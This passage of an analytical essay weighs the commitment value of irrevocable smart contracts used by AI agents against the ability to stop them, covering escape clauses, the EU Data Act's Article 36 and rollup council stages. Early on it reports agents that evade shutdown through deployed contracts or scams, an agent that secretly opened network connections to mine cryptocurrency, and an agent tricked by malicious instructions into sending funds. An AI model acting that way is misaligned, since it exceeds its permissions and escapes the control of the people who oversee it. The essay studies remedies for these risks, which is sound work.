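- *Anonymity*: a blockchain address does not reveal who controls it. Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an AI agent was behind it.
- *Automaticity*: a contract that guarantees payment helps the agent hire strangers. A reward for committing a crime could stay on offer long after the agent has gone.

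The last of these applies the commitment argument to a hired criminal. Irrevocable code reassures the criminal for the same reason it reassures the dataset supplier, which is that the buyer cannot refuse to pay. Marino and Juels add that developers can now run agents on decentralised networks, which could make the agent itself as hard to stop as its contracts.

Stopping an agent can achieve little even when no contract is left running, as an incident from 2026 shows. According to Marino and Juels, an autonomous agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody $100 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. Shutting the agent down then could have prevented another mistaken tip, but it could not have recovered the tokens because the blockchain had already processed a valid instruction. To get them back, the owner would have had to rely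 on the recipient's goodwill, a court, or one of the rare interventions described earlier.

A check before the transfer would have been much more useful, because the amount was 4,500 times what the agent intended. It also wouldn't have hurt the agent's credibility, since nobody had spent money expecting a $450,000 tip. Correction conflicts with commitment only when somebody relies on the agent's promise, which isn't the case for much of what an agent does with its money.

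Marino and Juels propose several remedies. Researchers could test agents before release for a tendency to create scams or hide their transactions. Developers could limit an agent's spending, require a human signature, make some transactions reversible, or build kill switches into the contracts that agents deploy. Exchanges and wallet companies could watch for harmful activity, and the issuers of some tokens could demand proof of human approval for unusual payments.

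How useful each remedy is depends on how the agent got access to cryptocurrency. If a developer gave it a wallet, the developer can attach limits to the wallet. But an agent may also get access on its own. Marino and Juels cite a case in which researchers at Alibaba discovered that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A spending limit on an official wallet would not restrain such an agent, and the agent is unlikely to add a kill switch to a contract it is trying to keep running. The main defences left are then testing and monitoring.

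Marino and Juels discuss three replies to their argument. One is that blockchains are easier to control than they suggest. Exchanges often have to identify their customers, issuers can freeze stablecoins, Ethereum's users reversed the DAO theft, and some contracts contain escape hatches. Marino and Juels accept that these controls reduce the harms, and several of their remedies depend on them. But an agent can learn to choose assets and exchanges with weaker controls. Most of the interventions described earlier also followed thefts of millions of dollars. Validators would probably not intervene if a contract took $50 from each of a thousand people.

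If developers learn to make agents safe, the danger of deliberate fraud may disappear, but agents can also lose money without bad intentions, as Lobstar Wilde did when it lost $450,000. To prevent such losses, agents would have to be extremely reliable as well as well-meaning, and attackers would have to stop finding ways to trick them. Marino and Juels mention another agent, AIxbt, that sent an attacker about $100,000 worth of ether after receiving malicious instructions.

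The best reply is that none of this is new. People have long used smart contracts for scams, and a contract keeps running when its human author dies or goes to prison. Marino and Juels answer that agents work on a much larger scale, make different mistakes, and tend to seek money as a step towards other goals. These seem more like differences of degree, so calling the harms "categorically new" is probably too strong. In practice, though, the remedies differ. The threat of prison deters some human fraudsters, whereas the obvious remedy for a faulty AI agent is to shut it down or retrain it, and neither affects a contract it has already deployed.

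### People who never agreed to the contract

The dataset supplier can read the contract and refuse it. The company also accepts some risk when it gives its agent a wallet, and can limit its loss by limiting what the wallet holds. If the code pays for the wrong file, the company loses the 60 it put at risk. It may be worth risking that amount to make a promise that suppliers believe.

Outsiders have made no such choice, and their losses can exceed the amount in the contract. Suppose the dataset contains medical records that the supplier had no right to sell, and an irrevocable contract pays for a new batch every month. The buyer and the supplier are both content, so neither has a reason to stop it. The victims of a pyramid scheme fall between the contracting parties and outsiders. They sent their money to the contract themselves, but if the agent misled them about what the contract did, they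 did not accept the real risk.

The parties to a contract therefore cannot decide for everyone whether it should be irrevocable. Suppose they gain 60 from each deal, and one deal in a hundred does 4,000 worth of harm to outsiders, an average of 40 per deal. A power to stop the contract would cut the average harm to 20, but it would also cut the parties' gain to 50 because some suppliers would hold back.

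| | Parties' gain | Average harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the contract | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Somebody can stop it | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The parties will leave out the power to stop the contract because they do better without it, even though leaving it out makes society worse off. The fifth premise of the commitment argument therefore has to include harm to outsiders as well as losses to the parties.

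The usual legal remedy is to let outsiders sue. If the patients could recover the full 40 on average, the parties would count the harm as their own cost and would choose the power to stop, since it would leave them with 30 instead of 20. If they still preferred irrevocable code for some deal, they would at least pay for the damage. Lawsuits also leave the promise between the parties intact. But the patients need to find a defendant who can afford to pay. They are least likely to succeed when the principal is anonymous or beyond the reach of the courts, which is also when an agent most needs binding code.

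Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding," which links an agent to a person or company who can answer for it. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when somebody needed it for legal action. The patients could then find the buyer, and the supplier's payment would stay irrevocable. But this would not stop the sale of next month's batch of records, and a rogue agent would have no reason to register. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, and somebody must be able to stop the contract before those harms happen.

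### A law that requires a way to stop

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data, already requires a power to intervene in smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article requires robust access controls, an archive of the code and transaction data, a mechanism for safe termination or interruption, and consistency with the agreement that the contract carries out. These duties apply to vendors of applications that use such contracts and to anyone whose work involves deploying them for others. A business that supplied escrow contracts for dataset sales would probably have to include a way to stop them.

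In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons. The Commission objected that terms such as "robustness" had no clear definition, that there were no common technical standards, and that businesses could not tell how to show they complied. It also considered the termination mechanism "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains built on immutable ledgers.

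Brando Benifei, who drafted the committee's opinion, wanted to keep the article. He accepted that the legal uncertainty needed attention, but argued that deleting the whole article would remove minimum safeguards that keep these contracts secure and controllable. His draft, dated 5 June 2026, was advice to the two committees in charge of the proposal, not the Parliament's position. Those committees published a joint draft report later that month, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

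Only one of the Omnibus's two parts has become law. The EU adopted the part on AI on 29 June 2026, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains. The other part covers the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on it. Talks with the Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 10 November. Article 36 therefore remained law at that date, and a business could not yet assume that the duty to provide a way to stop would disappear.

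The Commission's complaint about unclear terms is reasonable, but its point about immutable ledgers is weaker. An immutable ledger stores a pause function like any other code, so a termination mechanism is incompatible only with contracts that developers choose to make irrevocable, which the technology does not require. The law would bring back the risk of hold-up if the dataset buyer controlled the mechanism, but not if an independent body did.

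Article 36 would do little about the agent that launches a pyramid scheme, because the scheme shares no data and regulators may never find the agent. It matters more for the trade in medical records. If the EU deletes the article, developers can still include a way to stop their contracts, but buyers and suppliers will decide whether they do, and they have little reason to consider the people whose records they trade.

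## Commitments with limited exceptions

A contract can let somebody stop it in circumstances stated in advance and remain binding in all others. Such an exception is called an escape clause. It has to apply in real emergencies but not when a buyer would simply like to pay less.

Suppose the code in the dataset deal has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a fault would cost outsiders 1,000, perhaps because other applications rely on the same code. The average harm is then 20 per deal, and a pause would prevent half of it.

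| Arrangement | Parties' gain | Average harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable code | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| A pause, and the supplier accepts the deal | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| A pause, and the supplier refuses for fear of abuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pause adds 10 if the supplier accepts and loses 40 if the supplier doesn't, so a pause is worth having only if more than 80% of suppliers still accept. A good escape clause would keep the extra 10 while giving suppliers less to fear.

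### An override that costs something

In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a commitment with a limited exception for central banks. A government can make its promise of low inflation believable by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker responds too weakly to severe economic shocks. In Lohmann's model, the government can override the banker, but only at a cost. In normal times an override isn't worth the cost, so the banker acts independently. After an extreme shock it would be worth the cost, so the banker responds more strongly to avoid being overridden. If the government can choose both the banker and the cost of an override, it does better than with a banker it could never overrule.

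This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to prove there is an emergency. In the dataset deal, abusing the pause saves the buyer 40, while stopping faulty code saves outsiders 500. Someone who cared about both amounts and had to burn 100 to use the pause would use it only to stop faulty code. Any cost between 40 and 500 would have the same effect.

The cost of pausing has to suit the size of the deal, since 100 protects a payment of 60 but not one of 6,000. Whoever pays it also has to care about the losses a pause would prevent. Lohmann's government wants to protect the economy, but the dataset buyer may not care about outsiders, and a buyer who doesn't would never burn 100 to save them 500. The cost then prevents justified pauses as well as abuse, and the total falls back to 40, as with irrevocable code.

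### Exceptions that somebody checks

The buyer would be more willing to pause the code in a real emergency if it got its money back afterwards, but somebody would have to check that the emergency was real. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies a principal who lets an agent decide how much to spend. The agent knows more than the principal about what is needed but always wants to spend too much. The principal can pay to verify the agent's information.

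If verification is cheap enough, the best rule is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can spend any amount up to a limit without explanation. To spend more, it must request an audit, and if its need is great enough, it gets the amount the principal would have chosen. Auditing everybody is never the best rule, however cheap audits are, because even agents who are never audited are deterred from exaggerating a modest need by the audit that would follow.

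Halac and Yared point out that many real rules look like this. Pension plans let people withdraw savings early if they can document special conditions. Germany's limit on government borrowing used to allow an exception for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium." Since 2010 the exception has applied to natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a repayment plan. The newer wording is easier to check because it leaves less room for argument.

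When audits cost somewhat more, the best rule can be an odd one, under which the principal audits medium requests but lets the largest through unchecked. This saves on audits, but she must tolerate overspending that she would rather stop when the time comes. If she can't commit to that, the ordinary escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. A program could stick to the odd rule where a council would be tempted to make exceptions. But for most contracts, a rule that people can understand is probably worth more than the saving.

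In the dataset deal, suppose an arbiter charges 30 to find out whether there is an emergency. Checking every deal would cost 30 to save 10, but checking only when the buyer claims an emergency would cost about 0.6 per deal, as long as false claims are rare. A deposit can make them rare. The buyer must put it up to pause the contract, and loses it unless the arbiter confirms the emergency.

If the arbiter never makes mistakes, any deposit above 40 deters abuse, as explained earlier. The main model in Halac and Yared's paper also assumes perfect audits. If the arbiter wrongly confirms 20% of false claims, the buyer loses the deposit only 80% of the time, so the deposit must exceed 50 (40 ÷ 0.8).

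| False claims the arbiter wrongly confirms | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 90% | 400 |

These figures assume that the supplier settles for 20 before the arbiter rules, so the buyer saves 40 whatever the ruling. If the supplier can wait, and the contract pays the full 60 as soon as the arbiter rejects the claim, abuse works only when the arbiter makes a mistake. With a 20% error rate, abuse gains the buyer 8 on average, and a deposit above 10 is enough to deter it. A quick ruling can therefore replace most of the deposit.

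Neither arrangement works if the buyer can bribe the arbiter. A buyer who was sure of a favourable ruling would keep the deposit as well as the 40, so a bribe of 30 would be worth paying. An arbiter who handles thousands of deals has more to lose from a scandal than one the buyer found for a single deal.

### Who would pause a contract to save strangers

The deposit deters the buyer from pausing the contract without a valid reason, but it gives the buyer no incentive to pause when the code is faulty. If only outsiders suffer from the fault, a selfish buyer would leave the code running, because it gains nothing by pausing and may lose the deposit. For example, if the arbiter wrongly rejects 10% of genuine claims and the deposit is 51, an honest pause costs the buyer 5.1 on average.

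There is an exception if the pause also blocks the buyer's own payment. A real fault then gives the buyer an excuse to withhold payment, and the arbiter will confirm it. The buyer can then offer 20 for a dataset that has already arrived. The supplier would lose 40 in 2% of deals, or an average of 0.8 per deal, which it could accept. But a buyer who supplied the code might leave a fault in it for this purpose. It is safer to let the pause stop the faulty part of the contract while the supplier still gets paid for work it has delivered.

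A reward can make an honest pause worthwhile, but it also makes false claims more attractive, so the deposit has to rise with it. With the same error rates, a deposit of 52 and a reward of 6 would be just enough. An honest pause would bring the buyer an average of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 52 = 0.2, and a false one would bring 40 + 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 52 = −0.4. The rewards would cost only about 0.1 per deal. But the margins are so thin that a slightly less accurate arbiter would make honest pauses unprofitable or false ones profitable.

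The power to pause the code would probably be better held by someone who loses money when outsiders are harmed, such as an insurer that has promised to compensate them in full. Pausing faulty code saves the insurer 500, and it gains nothing if the supplier gets less than 60. But the insurance would cost an average of 10 per deal, which the parties would rather not pay, so the law or whoever runs the marketplace would have to require it.

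### Limits on what an agent may decide

When checking an agent's reasons is impractical, a principal can still limit what the agent may choose. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this for someone who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. Before deciding, this person learns how much they need the money, which nobody else can observe. Removing all choice would stop them from giving in to temptation, but also from spending more when they need to. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, which caps spending.

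Let θ be a person's need for money now. When planning ahead, the person values current spending c and savings k at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure satisfaction. When the time comes, the person acts on θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, which gives savings too little weight. A tempted person with need θ therefore makes the choice the planner would have made with the larger need θ/β. If θ/β is greater than any need that could arise, nothing could justify that choice, so there is no point in allowing it.

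The best cap is stricter than that. As Amador and colleagues show, it starts to bind at the need θₚ where

θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ]

The left side is the need that the tempted person acts on, and the right side is the average true need among everybody the cap affects. (If no θₚ in the possible range satisfies the equation because the temptation is too strong, one amount applies to everybody.)

They apply the same analysis to a government that overvalues public spending. A company that gives a purchasing agent a budget has a similar problem if the agent knows more than the company about each purchase but overvalues it. Suppose the true need is equally likely to be anything from half to one and a half times the average. The formula then gives these results.

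| How much the agent overvalues spending | Share of cases in which the cap binds |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the agent overvalues spending by 25%, the cap is the amount it would choose when the true need is 1. The agent treats this as a need of 1.25, which is also the average true need in the cases from 1 to 1.5. It should therefore hit its cap half the time. If the agent values spending at twice what it should, the company should leave it no discretion over the amount.

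A plain cap is the best rule if greater needs don't become rare too abruptly. For an agent that overvalues spending by 25%, this means the density of cases can fall by at most about 6% for each 1% rise in need. If it falls faster, the company might do better to forbid some middle amounts as well. The company must also have a fair idea of how biased the agent is, which is hard to know for a new agent.

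A spending cap barely weakens the agent's promise to a supplier. The company sets the cap before the agent makes a deal, and once the agent has locked 60 in a contract, the company can't take the money back by lowering the cap. But the cap does little to protect outsiders, because a contract that costs the agent 60 can cause 1,000 in harm.

### Contracts that somebody can replace

In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) found a case where some commitment survives even though someone can replace the contract at any time, as the holder of an upgrade key can.

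The Coase conjecture concerns a seller of something durable, such as a permanent software licence. Suppose half of the customers value it at 100 and the rest at 40, and the seller can't tell them apart. A seller who could promise never to cut the price would charge 100 and earn an average of 50 per customer. But once the keen customers have bought, the seller will want to cut the price to 40 to attract the others. Keen customers expect this and wait. If the seller can change the price quickly enough, it earns barely more than 40 per customer.

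In Brzustowski and colleagues' model, the seller can offer contracts that set terms for many periods ahead. Each period, the seller either keeps the previous period's contract or replaces it. In Laffont and Tirole's earlier model (1988), contracts lasted only one period, so the seller had nothing to keep. With the longer contracts, the conjecture fails. The seller's profit exceeds the low valuation by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero, however patient the parties are.

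A contract that can be replaced is therefore not always equivalent to no contract. But this does little to help the dataset supplier, because after delivery a buyer with an upgrade key gains 40 by replacing the contract and has no reason to keep the old one. A counterparty to an upgradeable contract still has to consider what the key holder would gain by using the key. The commitment in this result also benefits a monopolist, probably at the expense of keen customers.

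### What existing designs still promise

Developers have tried several kinds of exception in practice. The useful comparison is between what a counterparty can still rely on under each.

When a power expires on a fixed date, a counterparty can read the date in the code and rely on it. This suits the dataset deal, because a pause that expires when the supplier starts work leaves the promise intact, like the early off switch described above. It is riskier for a pool that holds deposits for years, because an attack may come after the pause has expired, as happened to some of Balancer's pools. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend that a pause expire only after the code has passed certain tests, such as a mathematical proof or a long period in which researchers look for serious bugs and find none. But somebody has to decide whether the code has passed, and a company that wants to keep its power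 could keep asking for more tests.

They also suggest that councils' powers should expire unless regularly renewed. This puts the burden on those who want the powers to continue, but renewal can become routine. Elem and Talmon mention that Israel has repeatedly renewed the state of emergency it declared in 1948, partly because other laws depend on it.

A contract can also promise advance notice of any change. However, *Beyond Stage 2* argues that even giving users 30 days to leave protects them less than a chain nobody can stop, partly because leaving can be prohibitively expensive.

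Curve, an exchange application on Ethereum, limits its emergency committee's powers. The committee can stop the payment of rewards in Curve's own token and pause a reserve that supports the price of its stablecoin. It cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. Depositors can therefore count on being able to withdraw even if the committee objects, but the committee also can't stop a thief from withdrawing. Elem and Talmon credit the committee with managing the response when Curve lost $62 million in July 2023, though the powers they list would not have let it keep the money in the pools.

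The same idea would work for a contract that buys medical records every month. Somebody could be allowed to cancel future batches but not the payment for a batch that has arrived. The supplier's investment in this month's batch would be safe, and cancelling would at least protect the patients from further sales. This limit seems the most useful one against hold-up, because it protects the money a counterparty has already earned and leaves everything else open to correction.

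Aave, the lending service, has a council of guardians who can pause one market or the whole application. Their authority lasts for a limited time. A program can check that enough guardians have signed and that their term hasn't ended, but a borrower has to trust them to judge whether there is really an emergency.

Other designs turn more of the mandate into code. In *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, Talmon and Elem (2026) describe a committee that decides whether proposed changes to the Cardano blockchain fit its constitution. The interim committee had seven members with terms of about a year, and needed five votes to approve a proposal. Scripts enforce some of the constitution's limits by checking the numbers in a proposal, so nobody has to trust the committee to apply those limits, but the others still depend on people.

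Cardano's voters can dismiss the committee, but only with at least 67% of the vote among elected representatives and 51% among block producers. Every proposal that needs the committee's approval then has to wait until voters elect a new committee. This resembles Lohmann's arrangement because voters can overrule the committee but have a reason not to do so over a small disagreement.

After StakeWise's emergency group destroyed the Balancer thief's tokens and reissued them, the team instead asked for a vote on giving up the power to do this again. Giving it up would free token holders from worrying that seven key holders might destroy their tokens. But one theft doesn't make another less likely, so the case for having the power was as good as before. The difference was probably that everybody had now seen it used. If developers generally renounce a power after its first use, it can rescue their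 users only once.

When transactions are checked before execution, nobody has to make a decision during a crisis. The Credible Layer, described earlier, rejects any transaction that would break a rule on an application's list. According to Elem and Talmon, the early adopters each wrote between one and six rules. A supplier can read a list that short before starting work, and the rules apply equally to the buyer's friends and enemies. However, the supplier also needs to know who can add to the list. If the buyer can add a rule after delivery that blocks payments of 60, the buyer can use the list to stop the payment, just as it could with a pause.

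### Why Maker withdrew its emergency shutdown

Maker, a stablecoin issuer now called Sky, once had an unusually drastic exception. Its Emergency Shutdown Module could close the whole system, unwind all positions and return the collateral behind the stablecoin to users. In principle this was a strong promise, since users would get their collateral back even if everything else failed. Sky has since withdrawn the mechanism.

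Elem and Talmon give two reasons. Somebody might have triggered the shutdown out of malice, and unwinding so many positions would have taken immense coordination. Both are plausible, though this is their reading and not a statement by Sky.

Making an override expensive does not always prevent malicious use. Suppose triggering a shutdown costs $10 million. That would stop somebody who was merely annoyed with the project, but not a trader who had bet against Maker's tokens and stood to gain $30 million from the panic. Raising the cost to $40 million would stop the trader, but might also stop honest users from acting in a real emergency. The cost can block malicious shutdowns and still allow justified ones only if the justified ones are worth more to whoever has to pay.

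The second reason also explains why nobody would want to use the module. Many other applications accepted Maker's currency, so a shutdown would have disrupted them too. Elem and Talmon know of no major application that has carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis. When the stablecoin USDC lost its peg in 2023, Maker's voters changed particular settings instead. People will hesitate to use an exception that does enormous damage, and the same damage lets an attacker use it as a threat.

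### When a council should lose its override

Many rollups also have a council that can overrule the code. A rollup, such as Arbitrum One, is a chain that processes transactions itself but relies on Ethereum for security. Its proof system checks that the balances it reports to Ethereum follow from its transactions. An attacker may be able to take everything if the proof system has a bug, and so may the council if it is corrupt.

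Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, calculates which danger is greater. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, distinguishes three stages:

- At stage 0, a simple majority of the council can overrule the proof system.
- At stage 1, it takes at least 75% of the council, and enough members to block a decision must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup.
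- At stage 2, the council can act only if there is a provable bug, for example when two proof systems disagree. It can then choose between their answers but not invent its own.

He assumes that each council member independently has a 10% chance of being "broken," which covers a hacked key, a bribe and a refusal to sign. The stage 0 council has seven members and needs four votes, and the stage 1 council has eight and needs six. For simplicity he assumes only one proof system, so the council has nothing to do at stage 2.

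Let p be the probability that the proof system fails. A stage 0 rollup fails if at least four of the seven members are broken, which has a probability of 0.27%. A stage 1 rollup fails if at least six of the eight members are broken, which has a probability of about 0.0023%. It also fails if the proof system fails and at least three members are broken, leaving too few others to correct the mistake. This adds about 3.8% of p to the probability of failure. A stage 2 rollup fails with probability p.

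Setting these equal gives the two points at which the safest stage changes. Stage 0 is safest if p is above 7.1%, stage 2 is safest below about 0.0024%, or one in 41,000, and stage 1 is safest in between. ForkLog reports that most major rollups were still at stage 1 in early 2026. Buterin's figures would justify staying at stage 1 unless a team could show that its proof system was nearly perfect, although the teams may have had other reasons to keep their councils.

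The second figure depends almost entirely on the members breaking independently. Six separate accidents are extremely unlikely, but one event can affect everybody. A court could order all the members to sign, or they could all use the same faulty device. The attack on Radiant Capital, in which thieves got into several developers' devices, was closer to one event than to a series of accidents. The table adds a small chance of a shared failure to Buterin's assumptions. Its last row covers a case in which the company behind the rollup appoints all seven members at stage 0 and five of the eight at stage 1.

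| Shared failure | Stage 0 is safest if p is above | Stage 2 is safest if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 0.0024% |
| 0.1% chance that the whole council fails | 7.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% chance that the whole council fails | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% chance that all the company's members fail | 22% | 0.29% |

Even a 0.1% chance of a shared failure raises the second threshold more than fortyfold. A rollup with a fairly good proof system should then drop the override much sooner than the original calculation suggests. Buterin accepts that members are not really independent, and expects this to make stages 1 and 2 both more attractive. The last row supports him, because outsiders on a stage 1 council protect it when the company fails. But if the whole council fails at once, stage 1 gains nothing over stage 0, and only stage 2 looks better.

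The 10% figure is also a guess. If each member had only a 1% chance of breaking, independently of the others, stage 2 would be safest only if the proof system had less than a one in 36 billion chance of failing, which nobody could show about any program. L2BEAT, an organisation that rates rollups, uses Buterin's calculation but warns that such probabilities are subjective.

A few months without a failure don't show that a rollup's code is safe. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin highlights risk of weak proof systems in Ethereum Layer-2 rollout* reports that Daniel Wang, the founder of the Loopring Foundation, wanted a "BattleTested" label for rollups whose code had been live for six months and had consistently secured more than $100 million. But a system with a 20% chance of failing in any six months would still earn the label four times out of five. Buterin, who was responding to Wang, would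 prefer to see audits and other measures of the proof system's maturity published next to a rollup's stage.

A rollup can also use several proof systems. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin proposes using three of different types and requiring two to agree to settle a result. If each has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. Here too, the failures may not be independent, because programmers who misread the same rule could build the same mistake into all three.

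Separate proof systems also provide a good escape clause. Optimism's *The endgame for decentralization in the OP ecosystem is Stage 2* quotes the requirement that, if the code has no bugs, no group may post a result other than the code's output, even by unanimous vote. When two systems that should agree give different answers, at least one must be wrong, and a program can detect this without trusting anybody's account of an emergency. This comes close to the easy verification that Halac and Yared's rule needs. However, this check misses bugs that make both systems give the same wrong answer, so the council has no power to act on them.

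The dataset deal could use a similar rule. Two independent services would check whether the file had arrived and met the agreed description. If their answers matched, nobody could stop the resulting payment or refund. If they differed, an arbiter would choose between payment and refund. The buyer could no longer create an emergency alone, but it could still try to bribe one of the services and then the arbiter.

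Some people object to stage 1 because the required six of the eight council members may not sign in time to stop an attack. Buterin proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks to give the others time to act. On his assumptions, however, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is broken. A delay wouldn't let that member take any money, and for most users it would be only a nuisance. But a supplier who needed the 60 this week might accept less to avoid the wait, so a buyer who controlled one council member could use the delay for hold-up.
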